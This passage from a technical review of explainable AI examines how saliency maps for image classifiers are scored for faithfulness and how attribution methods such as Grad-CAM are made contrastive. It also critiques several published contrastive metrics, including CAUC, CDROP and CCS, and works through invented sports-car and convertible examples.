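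The rankings reversed when the least relevant pixels were removed first instead of the most relevant, although both tests should favour the same methods if they measure faithfulness. The edge detector was among the best when the least relevant pixels went first. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that this is because an edge detector gives low values to large areas of uniform colour, and painting over those areas removes little information. The rankings also depended on the fill colour. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, the gradient × input method ranked first if they replaced pixels with the average colour, but SHAP ranked first if they used random colours.

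They also checked whether each score ranked the methods in the same order from photo to photo. Their measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 when the order is always the same and 0 when it is random, and researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 when they left out the edge detector. The averages over all 10,000 photos were precise, so a benchmark with fixed settings can give a repeatable ranking of methods, but that ranking is a poor guide to which method gives the better map for the photo a user is looking at.

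These results come from one network and one set of photos, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as an illustration of what can go wrong. They advise others to run the same checks on their own models. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, also use ideas from psychological testing to check how reliable such metrics are, and warn that many are based on intuition.

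A more basic fault of some scores is that a map with no information can do well on them. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) shows this with Fake-CAM, a map with the same value everywhere except a zero in the top-left corner. Multiplying a photo by this map changes almost nothing, so the classifier stays confident. The table shows the results for one network, VGG-16, on the 50,000 photos of the ImageNet validation set.

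| Score | Better if | Fake-CAM | Range of the five real methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Drop | lower | 0.15 | 26.13 to 73.84 |
| Average Increase | higher | 45.51 | 4.09 to 24.75 |
| Deletion | lower | 32.87 | 8.82 to 11.59 |
| Insertion | higher | 35.70 | 14.95 to 47.00 |

Fake-CAM easily beat the real methods on Average Drop and Average Increase. On VGG-16, it had by far the worst deletion score but beat three of the five real methods on insertion, including Grad-CAM. On the other five networks, it came last on both deletion and insertion. *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (2023) credits Poppi and colleagues with showing that all four scores are easy to manipulate, but their results do not support this for deletion.

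Poppi and colleagues responded with a combined score, ADCC, which also penalises maps that highlight too much. Fake-CAM gets almost zero on it. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) got around ADCC with a map set to 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. This map did about as well as real methods on both Average Drop and ADCC, but scored low on ROAD.

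Domeniconi and colleagues tested which scores to trust on artificial images where they could be fairly sure of the right answer. They placed coloured shapes on crowded cartoon backgrounds that contained no clues to the class, and trained networks to about 99% accuracy. A good map should therefore highlight only the shape. They ran ten attribution methods and calculated how strongly each score correlated with how well the maps matched the shapes. Average Drop had the weakest correlation. Their own combination of ROAD with two other scores had the strongest, though ROAD alone did about as well on a second artificial dataset. This is encouraging for tests that remove pixels, provided the fill is chosen carefully. Real photos are harder because the background often does contain clues, and nobody knows in advance which ones the network uses.

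The breast MRI study shows how much the fill can matter. It compared six versions of class-specific attribution methods with a random ranking of patches on 116 test scans. When patches were replaced with a value darker than anything in the scans, the six versions had deletion scores between 0.346 and 0.358. The random ranking scored 0.355, so the test barely distinguished real maps from random ones. Attention masking, which excludes patches from the network's calculations instead of replacing them, separated them much more clearly. The random ranking scored 0.512, and the two best versions scored 0.336.

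*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* concludes that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how patches are hidden. Its figures support a weaker conclusion for the best methods, since Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the top two however the patches were hidden. They changed places, but the gap between them was never more than 0.010, well within the margin of error. The study did not vary the size of the patches. In a separate study, Tomsett and colleagues removed single pixels because larger patches require assumptions about the size of the relevant features.

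In the MRI study, the researchers averaged each method's maps over the three diagnoses, so the maps no longer referred to any one diagnosis. Grad-CAM's deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random, and Gradient Attention Rollout's rose to 0.409. Other methods' scores hardly changed. The averaged maps also marked evidence against a diagnosis as important, so averaging may not account for the whole change. The results still suggest that a deletion test can reward a map for being specific to its class, even though the test tracks only one probability.

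Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) conclude from their experiments in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* that existing evaluations do not compare saliency maps fairly or meaningfully, and that the maps contain too little information about how classes relate to each other. If the second conclusion is right, better scoring would not be enough to answer a contrastive question. The MRI results suggest that the first conclusion is too broad, since at least one version of the deletion test clearly separated some methods from a random ranking.

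### Why researchers keep using them

Recent papers suggest that tests of a single class are still normal practice. Domeniconi and colleagues describe Average Drop as widely adopted, though it did poorly in their own tests. In *Saliency-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues list insertion and deletion as examples of faithfulness scores and use insertion. *JAFAR* (2025) evaluates its maps by the change in the predicted class's confidence. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) warns that Fake-CAM can get nearly perfect scores on several metrics, but reports one of them, Average Increase, along with ADCC. None of these sources counts how many papers use each test, so it is reasonable to call the tests common but not to claim that most papers rely on them.

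Deletion tests are popular because they need only a photo, a map and a working classifier. The MRI study removed patches in steps of 5%, which takes about 20 runs of the classifier per map. ROAR, by contrast, requires training new networks, and localization tests require someone to mark the objects.

Leaving people out also avoids rewarding a map for being plausible instead of faithful. If a classifier relied on the snow behind a husky, a deletion test would give a good score to a map that highlighted the snow.

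In principle, researchers can also use the scores to compare any number of methods on the same photos and classifier. Comparing scores from different papers is less reliable, because Tomsett and colleagues found little consistency in how researchers calculate them.

Finally, a pointwise test needs only the predicted class, which the classifier supplies, while a contrastive test also needs an alternative class, or foil, for every photo. The runner-up is an obvious choice, but it may not be the class the user had in mind. A pointwise test is also a fair check on a method meant to explain a single class's score. Elisha and colleagues reuse existing attribution methods for contrastive questions, and a method that cannot find the pixels behind one score is a poor starting point for explaining the difference between two scores.

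## How an explanation is made contrastive

Most attribution methods can answer "Why a sports car rather than a convertible?" without any change to the method itself. The researcher only has to replace the target function. Instead of the logit of class A, the method explains the logit of A minus the logit of the foil B:

d = y(A) − y(B)

The softmax probabilities of the two classes have the same denominator, so d = log(p(A) / p(B)). It is positive when A is more probable and negative when B is, and the logits of other classes do not affect it.

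In the invented example, the intact photo has a probability of 0.60 for sports car and 0.30 for convertible, so d is 0.69. With the body hidden, the probabilities fall to 0.10 and 0.05, but their ratio is still two to one, so d stays the same. With the roofline hidden, d drops to −0.96. A map of d should therefore highlight the roofline and leave out the body, even though hiding the body lowers the sports car probability more than hiding the roofline does.

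Subtracting probabilities instead of logits would make the body seem to matter to the contrast, although it does not favour either class over the other. When the body disappears, the gap between the two probabilities shrinks from 0.30 to 0.05 because both classes lose most of their probability.

### Grad-CAM with two classes

Elisha and colleagues show how to adapt Grad-CAM, which builds its map from the stack of grids in the network's last convolutional layer. With G(k) for grid number k, the steps are:

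1. Run the classifier on the photo and subtract the logit of B from the logit of A.
2. Calculate the derivative of this difference with respect to every cell of every grid.
3. Average the derivatives over each grid, which gives one weight per grid, w(k).
4. Multiply each grid by its weight and add the results: M(A, B) = Σ w(k) G(k).
5. Enlarge the sum to the size of the photo.

Ordinary Grad-CAM also sets negative values to zero, an operation known as ReLU. The contrastive version omits this step because a negative value now means that the region favours B.

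The derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives, so each grid's weight is its weight for A minus its weight for B. The finished map is therefore the difference between two pointwise maps, M(A, B) = M(A) − M(B). The same is true of every method that is linear in the target function. These methods include plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and also RISE, because its map is an average of masks weighted by the score.

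Applying ReLU, taking absolute values, or rescaling each map to the same range breaks the rule. The invented numbers below show the result of subtracting two ordinary Grad-CAM maps.

| Map | Body | Roofline |
|---|---|---|
| Sports car | 5 | 2 |
| Convertible | 5 | −3 |
| Sports car minus convertible | 0 | 5 |
| The same subtraction after ReLU on both maps | 0 | 2 |

The fixed roofline is evidence for sports car and even stronger evidence against convertible. ReLU sets the −3 to zero before the subtraction, so the last row understates how much the roofline matters.

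The body supports both classes equally, so subtraction removes it. This agrees with Lipton's difference condition, under which a cause present in both cases does not explain the contrast. A contrastive map holds no information that the two pointwise maps lacked, but it is useful because people cannot subtract two similar heat maps by eye.

Pointwise maps for different classes are sometimes so alike that they do not separate different objects. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) gives the example of a photo of a zebra and an elephant. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a class's score backwards through the network by fixed rules, produced the same map for both classes, highlighting both animals. Two contrastive versions of LRP highlighted only the animal of the class being explained.

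### Why a map of a probability is already partly contrastive

As the bird photos showed, a map of p(A) counts evidence for rival classes against A, even though nobody has named a foil. To see how much each rival counts, take the logarithm of the softmax formula:

log p(A) = y(A) − log Σ exp y(k)

Write ∇ for the gradient, the list of derivatives with respect to every pixel or grid cell. The gradient of the last term is an average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. Since the gradient of p(A) is p(A) times the gradient of log p(A),

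∇p(A) = p(A) × [∇y(A) − Σ p(k) ∇y(k)]

Now suppose that A and B hold all the probability, so that p(B) = 1 − p(A). The expression becomes

∇p(A) = p(A) p(B) × [∇y(A) − ∇y(B)]

The bracket is the gradient of d, so a gradient map of p(A) has the same pattern as the contrastive map and differs only in scale. A map of p(B) has that pattern with the signs reversed, which explains why the probability maps for the two leading bird species were almost complementary. A map of y(A) contains no information about B.

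With more than two classes, the contrast includes every rival. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, call this weighted contrast. Their formula subtracts a weighted average of the other classes' maps from the map for A, weighting each class by its probability divided by 1 − p(A). In the invented photo, convertible has a weight of 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75, and all the other classes share the remaining 0.25. Wang and Wang prove that, for plain gradients, weighted contrast is equivalent to explaining p(A), and they extend the result to several other methods, including Grad-CAM without ReLU. One backward pass from the probability is therefore enough in practice.

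They also give a reason to distrust maps of a single logit. In a linear model, adding the same amount to a feature's weight for every class changes all the logits equally, so the probabilities stay the same. But it changes the feature's importance in a map of y(A), though not in a map of the difference between logits.

Researchers do not always say which number they explain. Integrated Gradients was proposed for probabilities, according to Wang and Wang, but classifiers built with PyTorch, a popular software library, usually leave out the softmax step. Running the method on such a classifier produces a map of the logit. Two papers could therefore use the same method but answer different questions, one about the probability and the other about the logit.

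### Tests of weighted contrast

Wang and Wang compared weighted contrast with a map of the logit and with two simpler contrasts. Mean contrast subtracts the unweighted average of the maps for all the other classes, and max contrast subtracts only the map for the highest-scoring other class.

One experiment used nine networks and the 50,000 photos of the ImageNet validation set. It changed each photo very slightly, moving each pixel value up or down according to the sign of the map at that point. Changes based on weighted contrast raised the probability of the class and the network's accuracy more than the alternatives did. Changes in the class's logit did not match changes in probability or accuracy, because a rival class's logit can rise at the same time.

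Another experiment used five sets of photos, each with similar classes: birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars. Wang and Wang kept either the pixels with positive values on the map or those with negative values, and blurred or painted over the rest. They measured the relative probability of the two leading classes, ignoring all others. They included only photos whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1.

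Eriksson and colleagues repeated the bird part of this experiment with their own code. The table shows the relative probability of the class that the Grad-CAM map explained when the other pixels were blurred. For the intact photos, the leading class averaged about 0.71 and the second about 0.29.

| Class and pixels kept | Wang and Wang: logit map | Wang and Wang: weighted contrast | Eriksson and colleagues: logit map | Eriksson and colleagues: weighted contrast |
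|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading class, positive | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Leading class, negative | 0.440 | 0.248 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second class, positive | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Second class, negative | 0.418 | 0.137 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The clearest difference is in the third row. Keeping the pixels that a logit map marks as evidence for the second class leaves that class behind the leader, while keeping those that weighted contrast marks moves it well ahead. On Wang and Wang's photos of cars, the logit map raised the second class from 0.279 to 0.552, which put it slightly ahead, but weighted contrast raised it to 0.830.

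Reproducing these results took some effort because the 2022 paper had no link to working code and its equation for changing the pixels contained errors. The paper gave the limit on the size of the changes as 0.001, but the researchers told Eriksson and colleagues they had used 0.003. With the corrections, the pattern of the original results held. The review also confirmed that mean contrast is almost identical to the logit map. With 200 bird species, each rival's map counts for only 1/199 of what is subtracted, and positive and negative values tend to cancel.

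The agreement between the two papers makes the numbers credible, but the test favours weighted contrast because relative probability depends only on the difference between two logits, and weighted contrast explains something close to that difference. Eriksson and colleagues call the results "very expected" because a map made from the probability should do better than a map of the logit when the test measures probability. They also point out that the Grad-CAM paper had already mentioned explaining the probability. They see the main contribution as the clear maps of what matters for a particular class and the proof of what such a map means.

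The method works less well when the classifier is confident. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the blurring test on photos whose second class had a probability below 0.1. Keeping the positive pixels gave nearly the same result with the logit map (0.981) as with weighted contrast (0.979). The results for the negative regions still differed, at 0.442 for the logit map and 0.351 for weighted contrast. They suggest that the many weak rival classes cancel one another out, and they found that maps for classes with high logits tend to have larger values.

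The weighted contrast is a problem for users who want to understand a confident mistake, because it weights each alternative class by its share of the remaining probability. Suppose a classifier gives husky 0.98 and wolf 0.001, and the animal is a wolf. Wolf then has a weight of 0.001 / 0.02, or 0.05, so the map mostly compares husky with classes other than wolf. Explaining y(husky) − y(wolf) instead gives wolf full weight regardless of its probability.

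The two versions are easy to confuse. Elisha and colleagues say they used Wang and Wang's method as contrastive Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, but they illustrate their adaptation with the difference between two logits. The two versions will produce similar maps if A and B together have most of the probability, but may not otherwise.

Eriksson and colleagues also tried other attribution methods and vision transformers. XGradCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, behaved much like the original. FullGrad produced maps that were negative everywhere, so the team had to rescale them before any contrast was visible. Vision transformers divide a photo into patches and let distant patches influence each other from the first layer. Most Grad-CAM maps for these networks made no sense, with or without contrast. Gradient-weighted attention rollout, which traces the flow of information between patches, gave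 better maps. For a photo with both pad thai and rice, it highlighted the noodles for one class and the rice for the other, and explaining the probability added detail.

### Using the training error

Another way to make Grad-CAM contrastive is to use the gradient of a loss function. In training, the loss measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, and its gradient shows how to reduce the error. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) calculates the loss as if the foil B were the correct label, then uses the gradient of that loss in place of the gradient of the class score.

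For classifiers, their loss is cross-entropy, which in this case is −log p(B). By the formula above, its gradient is

Σ p(k) ∇y(k) − ∇y(B)

This is the gradient of log p(B) with the sign reversed, so the method is closely related to Wang and Wang's. But it behaves differently when the classifier is confident. If A has nearly all the probability, the weighted average is close to ∇y(A), so the expression is close to the gradient of y(A) − y(B). The foil keeps its full weight, which a user needs when asking about a confident mistake.

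For a photo of a spoonbill, ordinary Grad-CAM highlights the body. When the question is why the bird is a spoonbill and not a flamingo, the map highlights the neck, which is long and S-shaped in flamingos. Similarly, the map highlights the snout when a bull mastiff is contrasted with a boxer, and the roof when a convertible is contrasted with a coupé. Prabhushankar and colleagues also set B to the predicted class, which shows what keeps the classifier from being certain. For a photo of a dog and a cat labelled bull mastiff, this map highlights the cat.

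These examples are plausible, but the researchers did not measure whether the maps are faithful.

The researchers also applied the idea to a network that rates image quality, asking why a photo scored 0.58 rather than 0.75 or 1. With squared error as the loss and a single output, changing the alternative rating only multiplies the gradient by a different number, which cannot move the highlighted region. The maps in the paper do differ, perhaps because the network rates a photo patch by patch and the researchers did not rescale the maps. A classifier doesn't have this problem because A and B have separate outputs.

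### Finding the object before comparing the labels

Photos often contain several objects, so the class with the second-highest score may describe a different object from the top class. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photo with a cello on the right and a guitar on the left. The classifier's output was 0.839 for cello, 0.081 for acoustic guitar, 0.036 for banjo, 0.021 for violin and 0.008 for electric guitar. Weighted contrast would mostly compare the cello with the guitar, so the map would largely show where the cello is. Someone asking why the instrument is not a violin would learn little from it.

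Xie and colleagues first sort the classes into confusion clusters, groups of labels that the classifier tends to give high probabilities at the same time. They run the classifier on the training photos, list the top classes for each photo, and group the classes with a program made for grouping words that often occur in the same documents. The clusters depend on the classifier, not on what the labels mean. Screwdriver and syringe are far apart in the WordNet hierarchy but close in the clusters because they look alike. Mouse and computer keyboard are together because they often appear in the same photo.

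The program then builds the explanation in two stages. First, it makes a map for each cluster and subtracts the map for the other clusters, which shows where the object is. Second, for each class within a cluster, it subtracts the map for the cluster's remaining classes and keeps only the part that lies on the object. In the example, the bottom of the instrument's body supported cello over violin, while the middle of the strings supported violin. The map for cello marked 2,377 pixels as salient, compared with 12,402 for the pointwise map.

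The method can subtract maps made by any attribution method. Xie and colleagues tried four on 10,000 ImageNet photos. RISE did best on their contrastive scores and marked the fewest pixels, and LIME did worst. Xie and colleagues report that the contrastive method also beat pointwise maps on these scores and in tests with people.

A contrastive explanation can help make sense of a model's mistake. For a photo of a padlock, the five leading labels were necklace, whistle, magnetic compass, stopwatch and wall clock, each with a probability of 0.13 or less. Two keys in the photo looked like the hands of a clock. The contrast between compass and stopwatch highlighted one area where a compass might have a ring and another where a stopwatch might have a button. The explanation is easy to follow, but the researchers supplied the words "ring" and "button".

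### Changing the photo or removing a concept

The methods described so far look for evidence in the photo that supports A over B. Counterfactual explanations look for a change that would turn the prediction from A into B, which is closer to the question "How to be that?" in the XAI Question Bank. Prabhushankar and colleagues mention a method by Goyal and colleagues that uses a second, "distractor" image to change the photo. Elisha and colleagues list *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) among the contrastive methods. Judging by its title, it combines the two approaches by basing a saliency map on counterfactuals.

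Wang and Wang did not compare weighted contrast with counterfactual methods, arguing that those methods answer a different question. Eriksson and colleagues accept this argument. Without this comparison, however, the experiments cannot show which approach is better for a user who would be content with either answer.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) explains a network's predictions with words instead of heat maps. Their program converts the network's internal representation of a photo into the representation used by CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, where each concept in a list, such as "harbour" or "forest", corresponds to a direction. It then erases concepts from the representation, converts it back and checks whether the network still predicts the same class.

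A contrastive explanation in their sense is a smallest possible set of concepts whose removal changes the prediction. Their abductive explanation is a smallest possible set that preserves the prediction when all other concepts are removed. The researchers tested three kinds of network on photos of animals and objects and on satellite images. For some photos of ships, the concept "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the label, while removing "bay" and "countryside" together changed it.

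Each concept has a positive or negative sign. In the ship example, "countryside" was negative, which means the network's description of the photo pointed away from countryside. The method can therefore use the absence of something as a reason, which a heat map does poorly.

But the contrast has no named foil. Removing "bay" and "countryside" counts as an explanation whether the label changes to truck or deer. The explanation answers "Why a ship rather than anything else?", the question Lipton found vague. A user who wanted to know why the label was ship and not airplane would need a stricter test that accepts only removals that change the label to airplane.

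A photo can also have many contrastive explanations, about 1,600 on average for car photos with one combination of search and erasure methods. Canizales and colleagues deal with this by counting how often each explanation recurs across photos with the same correct label or the same mistake. In the four cases they discuss in detail, at least one erasure method produced five or fewer explanations that together covered every photo. Explanations with one or two concepts usually covered more photos than longer ones.

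To make the search manageable, the researchers assume that restoring a concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. They report evidence for this in their networks, but it is a strong assumption for close decisions. If a car has a partly folded roof, restoring "folded roof" may well change the label from sports car to convertible. Some explanations are also strange. "Fairy" and "coal" were among the most common reasons for labelling a satellite image as annual crops. This could mean the network relies on irrelevant features, or that the translation into CLIP's concepts is poor.

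### What contrastive heat maps cannot show

A contrastive map adds little when the foil is implausible. If a photo of a bull mastiff contains no particular evidence for or against minibus, the map for minibus is nearly flat, and subtracting it leaves the ordinary map for bull mastiff. Prabhushankar and colleagues calculated the maps for all 999 possible foils and found that most were the same and highlighted the dog's face. This answer is correct, because almost everything about a dog's face distinguishes it from a minibus, but the user would have learned about as much from the pointwise question. Wang and Wang expect people to ask about similar classes, such as why an apple pie is not a bread pudding, rather than why it is not a Greek salad.

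A heat map also shows where a difference is but not what it is. The highlighted neck of the spoonbill could matter for its length, its curve or its colour. A viewer who already knows both birds can guess which, but one using the classifier to learn about birds cannot. One of the Merlin users made the same complaint about a pointwise map. Wang and Wang acknowledge that their explanations are limited to heat maps, and suggest using the highlighted regions to guide methods that generate or search for contrasting images.

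Absence is even harder to show on a map. Prabhushankar and colleagues have one success, a "no right turn" sign on which the map highlighted the place where the bottom of the arrow was missing. This can work because signs have a standard layout, so the missing part has an expected position. The viewer still has to realise that the red patch marks something missing. Grad-CAM also cannot highlight a point where every grid is zero, however important the absence is to the decision, because it multiplies the grids by their weights.

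Finally, the same region may contain the evidence for both classes. Suppose one grid responds to the shape of a car's roofline and another to its fabric texture, and both have the value 1 at the same cell. If the shape has a weight of +4 in favour of sports car and the texture has a weight of −4, the sum is zero, so the map is blank at the place that decides between the two labels. Xie and colleagues use an earlier layer of the network when they compare classes within a cluster. This gives a finer map that can separate evidence lying side by side, but not a shape from a texture at the same point, because the final map has only one number for each location.

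## Scoring an answer to "why A rather than B?"

If a map correctly marks the pixels that favour "sports car" over "convertible", hiding them should lower the model's output for "sports car" relative to "convertible". Elisha and colleagues discuss three earlier scores for contrastive explanations before proposing their own. The original definitions of those three scores support some of their objections but not others.

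### The Class Deviation Score

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), a different team from Wang and Wang, proposed the Class Deviation Score (CDS) in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map* as part of a method that explains a label by making small changes to the photo. To explain "Why class A?", the method adjusts the pixels slightly so that the logit of A falls while the other logits stay about the same. It then compares the network's feature maps for the original and altered photos, and treats features that weaken after the change as evidence for A.

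CDS checks whether the changes affected A and nothing else:

CDS = (fall in the logit of A) / (1 + D)

D measures how much the outputs for all the other classes changed relative to one another. It is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A higher CDS is better.

Elisha and colleagues object that CDS evaluates only class A and ignores any specific foil. CDS has no foil, as they say, but the other classes do affect the score, because D lowers it whenever the balance among them changes. This makes CDS even less suitable for contrastive questions than the objection implies. If hiding a region changes the prediction from sports car to convertible, CDS can penalise the increase for convertible as an unwanted side effect. Wang and colleagues answer "Why A rather than B?" by deliberately raising the logit of B, so CDS would penalise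 their method for raising it.

The invented example gives probabilities, not logits, so it does not determine each region's CDS, but it does show how the penalty works. In the intact photo, convertible has 75% of the probability not assigned to sports car. That share is 87% with the roofline hidden and 6% with the body hidden. CDS would therefore penalise the body more heavily and might favour the roofline, but only because hiding the roofline changes the balance among the classes other than sports car so little. The roofline would get no credit for convertible's lead over sports car.

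### Contrastive AUC and Contrastive Drop

Xie and colleagues designed two scores specifically for contrastive maps. Both use the deletion procedure, but after each removal the tester calculates

s = p(A) × (1 − p(B))

This number falls when A loses probability or B gains it. B can be a single class or several classes taken together. In the experiments, B was all the other top classes in A's confusion cluster.

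Contrastive AUC (CAUC) is the area under the curve of s, and lower is better. The tester removes only the salient pixels, meaning those with at least half the map's maximum value. Xie and colleagues wanted to focus on the strongest evidence and exclude the many pixels with a value of zero, which have no meaningful order. Maps differ in their number of salient pixels, so when comparing several maps, the tester uses the smallest number for all of them.

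This means that CAUC ignores some of the salient pixels on the larger maps. Contrastive Drop (CDROP) uses all of them:

CDROP = (s before removal − s after removal) / log₂(1 + max(n, t) / t)

Here n is the number of salient pixels and t is 5% of the pixels in the photo. A higher score is better. The divisor is 1 for maps with up to t salient pixels and grows slowly beyond that. Xie and colleagues included it because too many highlighted pixels can distract a viewer.

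The divisor can change which map scores higher. For the photo of the cello and the guitar, the contrastive map had a CDROP of 0.505 and the pointwise map had 0.309. If the photo had the usual 224 by 224 pixels, removing the pixels marked by the pointwise map lowered s by more, about 0.79 compared with 0.505. The pointwise map scored lower because it marked more than five times as many pixels. Some correction for size is reasonable, since removing more of a photo usually does more damage, but the amount of correction here comes from a rule about human perception. CDROP therefore partly measures how easy a map is to read.

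### Thresholds and multiplication

The threshold in CAUC is half the map's maximum, so the number of salient pixels depends on how the values are distributed, as Elisha and colleagues point out. A single very bright spot can leave few pixels above the cut-off, while a flat map may have thousands. Elisha and colleagues also say the threshold assumes many zero-valued pixels, while maps for transformers often have few, but half the maximum is a usable cut-off on any map, even one with no zeros.

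The original results show this effect. For the cello photo, a Grad-CAM map had a CAUC of 0.023 with 2,377 pixels removed. The same map's score improved to 0.0153 with 1,223 removed, the number of salient pixels on a sparser map made with RISE. Averaged over 10,000 ImageNet photos, the two-stage method with Grad-CAM and ResNet50 has a CAUC of 0.00578 in one comparison and 0.00311 in another, presumably because the second included sparser maps. Xie and colleagues warn that CAUC scores are not comparable when they cover different numbers of pixels.

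The printed CAUC of 0.0902 for the RISE map of the cello cannot be right. The 1,223 pixels are 2.4% of the photo and s is never above 1, so the area cannot exceed 0.024. The intended value was probably 0.00902.

According to Elisha and colleagues, CDROP inherits the core limitations of CAUC. It does keep the threshold and the multiplication, but it scores each map on that map's own salient pixels, so the other maps in the comparison do not affect its score. A different weakness is that CDROP uses only the values of s at the start and the end, so it ignores the order in which a map ranks its salient pixels.

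Their objection to multiplication is harder to reconcile with the definition. They write that CAUC penalises cases where B starts with a low probability, giving "misleadingly low CAUC values" to informative maps. But a low CAUC is a good score, as their results table indicates. A low p(B) also does not make s low, because 1 − p(B) is then close to 1. The objection would apply to a score of p(A) × p(B).

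Multiplication does cause a different problem. When p(B) stays near zero, s is nearly the same as p(A), so CAUC becomes an ordinary deletion test over a limited number of pixels. A large fall in p(A) can also produce a good score when B has gained nothing. The sports car example shows this:

| State of the photo | p(sports car) | Product s | Sports car minus convertible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.60 | 0.420 | +0.30 |
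| Body hidden | 0.10 | 0.095 | +0.05 |
| Roofline hidden | 0.25 | 0.088 | −0.40 |

The two regions score almost the same on the product, although hiding the roofline makes convertible the top class and hiding the body does not. The difference, in the last column, separates them clearly. This is a better argument for subtraction than the one Elisha and colleagues give.

### The RFxG score

The Contrastive Contrastivity Score (CCS) uses that difference. The procedure is:

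1. Make a contrastive map for classes A and B.
2. Black out the 10% of pixels with the highest values on the map.
3. Run the classifier and record f_A − f_B, where f is the softmax probability.
4. Repeat with the top 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%, and calculate the area under the curve.

In the experiments, A is the class the model predicts and B is the second-highest-scoring class in the same semantic group. The groups come from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and each contains at least five classes. Choosing B from the same group avoids comparing a dog with a minibus, but B may still describe a different object. In the cello photo, B would probably be acoustic guitar, since both are stringed instruments, whereas the confusion clusters of Xie and colleagues would give violin.

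In the example, hiding the body reduces the gap between sports car and convertible by 0.25, and hiding the roofline reduces it by 0.70. If a larger reduction is better, the roofline should rank first, which reverses the result of the deletion test. Suppose again that each region covers a tenth of the photo and that two maps differ only in which of the two they rank first. Their curves then differ only at the 10% step. With straight lines between the recorded points, the areas differ by only 0.0225, because the 10% step is the curve's first point and so has half the weight of a point in the middle.

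Fixed percentages remove the dependence on a map's maximum value, but they bring back the problem CAUC's threshold was meant to avoid. On ResNet50, the four attribution methods that Xie and colleagues tested with their two-stage approach marked an average of 1,282 to 4,194 salient pixels, or about 3% to 8% of the photo. The first CCS mask is larger than that. If most of a map is zero, the later masks hide pixels in an arbitrary order. If the map has negative values, the later masks start to hide evidence for the other class, which reverses the direction in which the gap changes.

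### The sign and the starting gap

The printed definition of CCS is inconsistent with the rest of the paper. It uses a map that explains why class B is predicted over class A, calculates f_A − f_B, and treats a higher score as better. This works if B is the predicted class, because hiding the evidence for B should raise f_A − f_B. But elsewhere in the paper A is the predicted class, and the appendix describes contrastive maps built from f_A − f_B, which explain why A is predicted over B.

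Combining that map with the printed score would reward the wrong result. Hiding the roofline would give −0.40, hiding the body +0.05, and hiding irrelevant pixels +0.30. The worst map would win. Two readings avoid this:

| | Map explains B over A, as printed | Roles of A and B swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why convertible rather than sports car? | Why sports car rather than convertible? |
| Number scored | p(sports car) − p(convertible) | p(convertible) − p(sports car) |
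| Nothing relevant hidden | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Body hidden | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Roofline hidden | −0.40 | +0.40 |

Under the first reading, CCS tests a map of the evidence for the losing class. A good map would mark evidence for convertible, such as a fabric-like texture on the roof, and hiding it would raise the gap above +0.30. Marking the body or the roofline should score poorly because neither favours convertible over sports car. But a map of irrelevant pixels starts with a respectable score of +0.30 and keeps it until the masks cover something important.

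For attribution methods that are linear in the target function, the map for B over A is the map for A over B with the signs reversed. Hiding the pixels with its highest values first is therefore the same as hiding the least relevant pixels first on the ordinary contrastive map. Tomsett and colleagues found that an edge detector did well on such a test, although it does not use the classifier. The same could happen here, because a map can keep the gap between A and B wide just by ranking plain background to be masked first.

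Under the second reading, CCS scores answers to the question users would normally ask. The roofline gets the best score, and irrelevant pixels get a poor one. This reading requires A to mean the foil in the definition and the predicted class everywhere else.

The published scores fit the second reading less well. They are all positive, ranging from about 12 to 25, apparently in hundredths. With the roles swapped, each photo's curve would start from a negative gap, so scores this high would require the foil to lead by a wide margin on average while black masks covered up to 90% of the photo. That seems unlikely, since heavy masking usually lowers both probabilities. The scores could also be positive if Elisha and colleagues subtracted the starting gap in practice, as they do for the corresponding values in their other three metrics. The paper does not make clear which calculation they used,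 but the code released with it should.

Subtracting the starting gap would make the score easier to interpret:

improvement = (f_A − f_B before removal) − (f_A − f_B after removal)

With a map of A over B, hiding irrelevant pixels then scores 0, hiding the body scores 0.25 and hiding the roofline scores 0.70. The correction shifts the scores of all methods tested on the same photos and classifier equally, so it does not change their ranking, but it does matter for comparisons between classifiers. The highest CCS is about 25 on both convolutional networks and about 20 on both vision transformers. Without the starting gaps, readers cannot tell how much of this difference comes from the maps and how much from the networks' confidence.

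### Problems shared with deletion tests

All scores computed by hiding pixels depend on the fill, but a contrastive score has an additional weakness. A black patch over the roof of a sports car may look like the black fabric roof of a convertible. The patch could then raise the probability of convertible, even if the original roofline had little influence. A deletion score would count only the drop in the probability of sports car, while CCS would also count the rise for convertible.

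Elisha and colleagues report similar results with blurring, noise and texture-preserving inpainting, which fills the gap with plausible image content. The agreement supports their averages, but a filled patch could still mislead the classifier on a particular photo. A tester could check by repeating the removal with different fills and looking for regions that favour B with only one fill.

CCS also counts damage unrelated to the contrast, such as hiding the body, which narrows the gap by 0.25. A mask that made the whole car unrecognisable would narrow it by about 0.30. Only a gap below zero shows that the foil has overtaken the predicted class.

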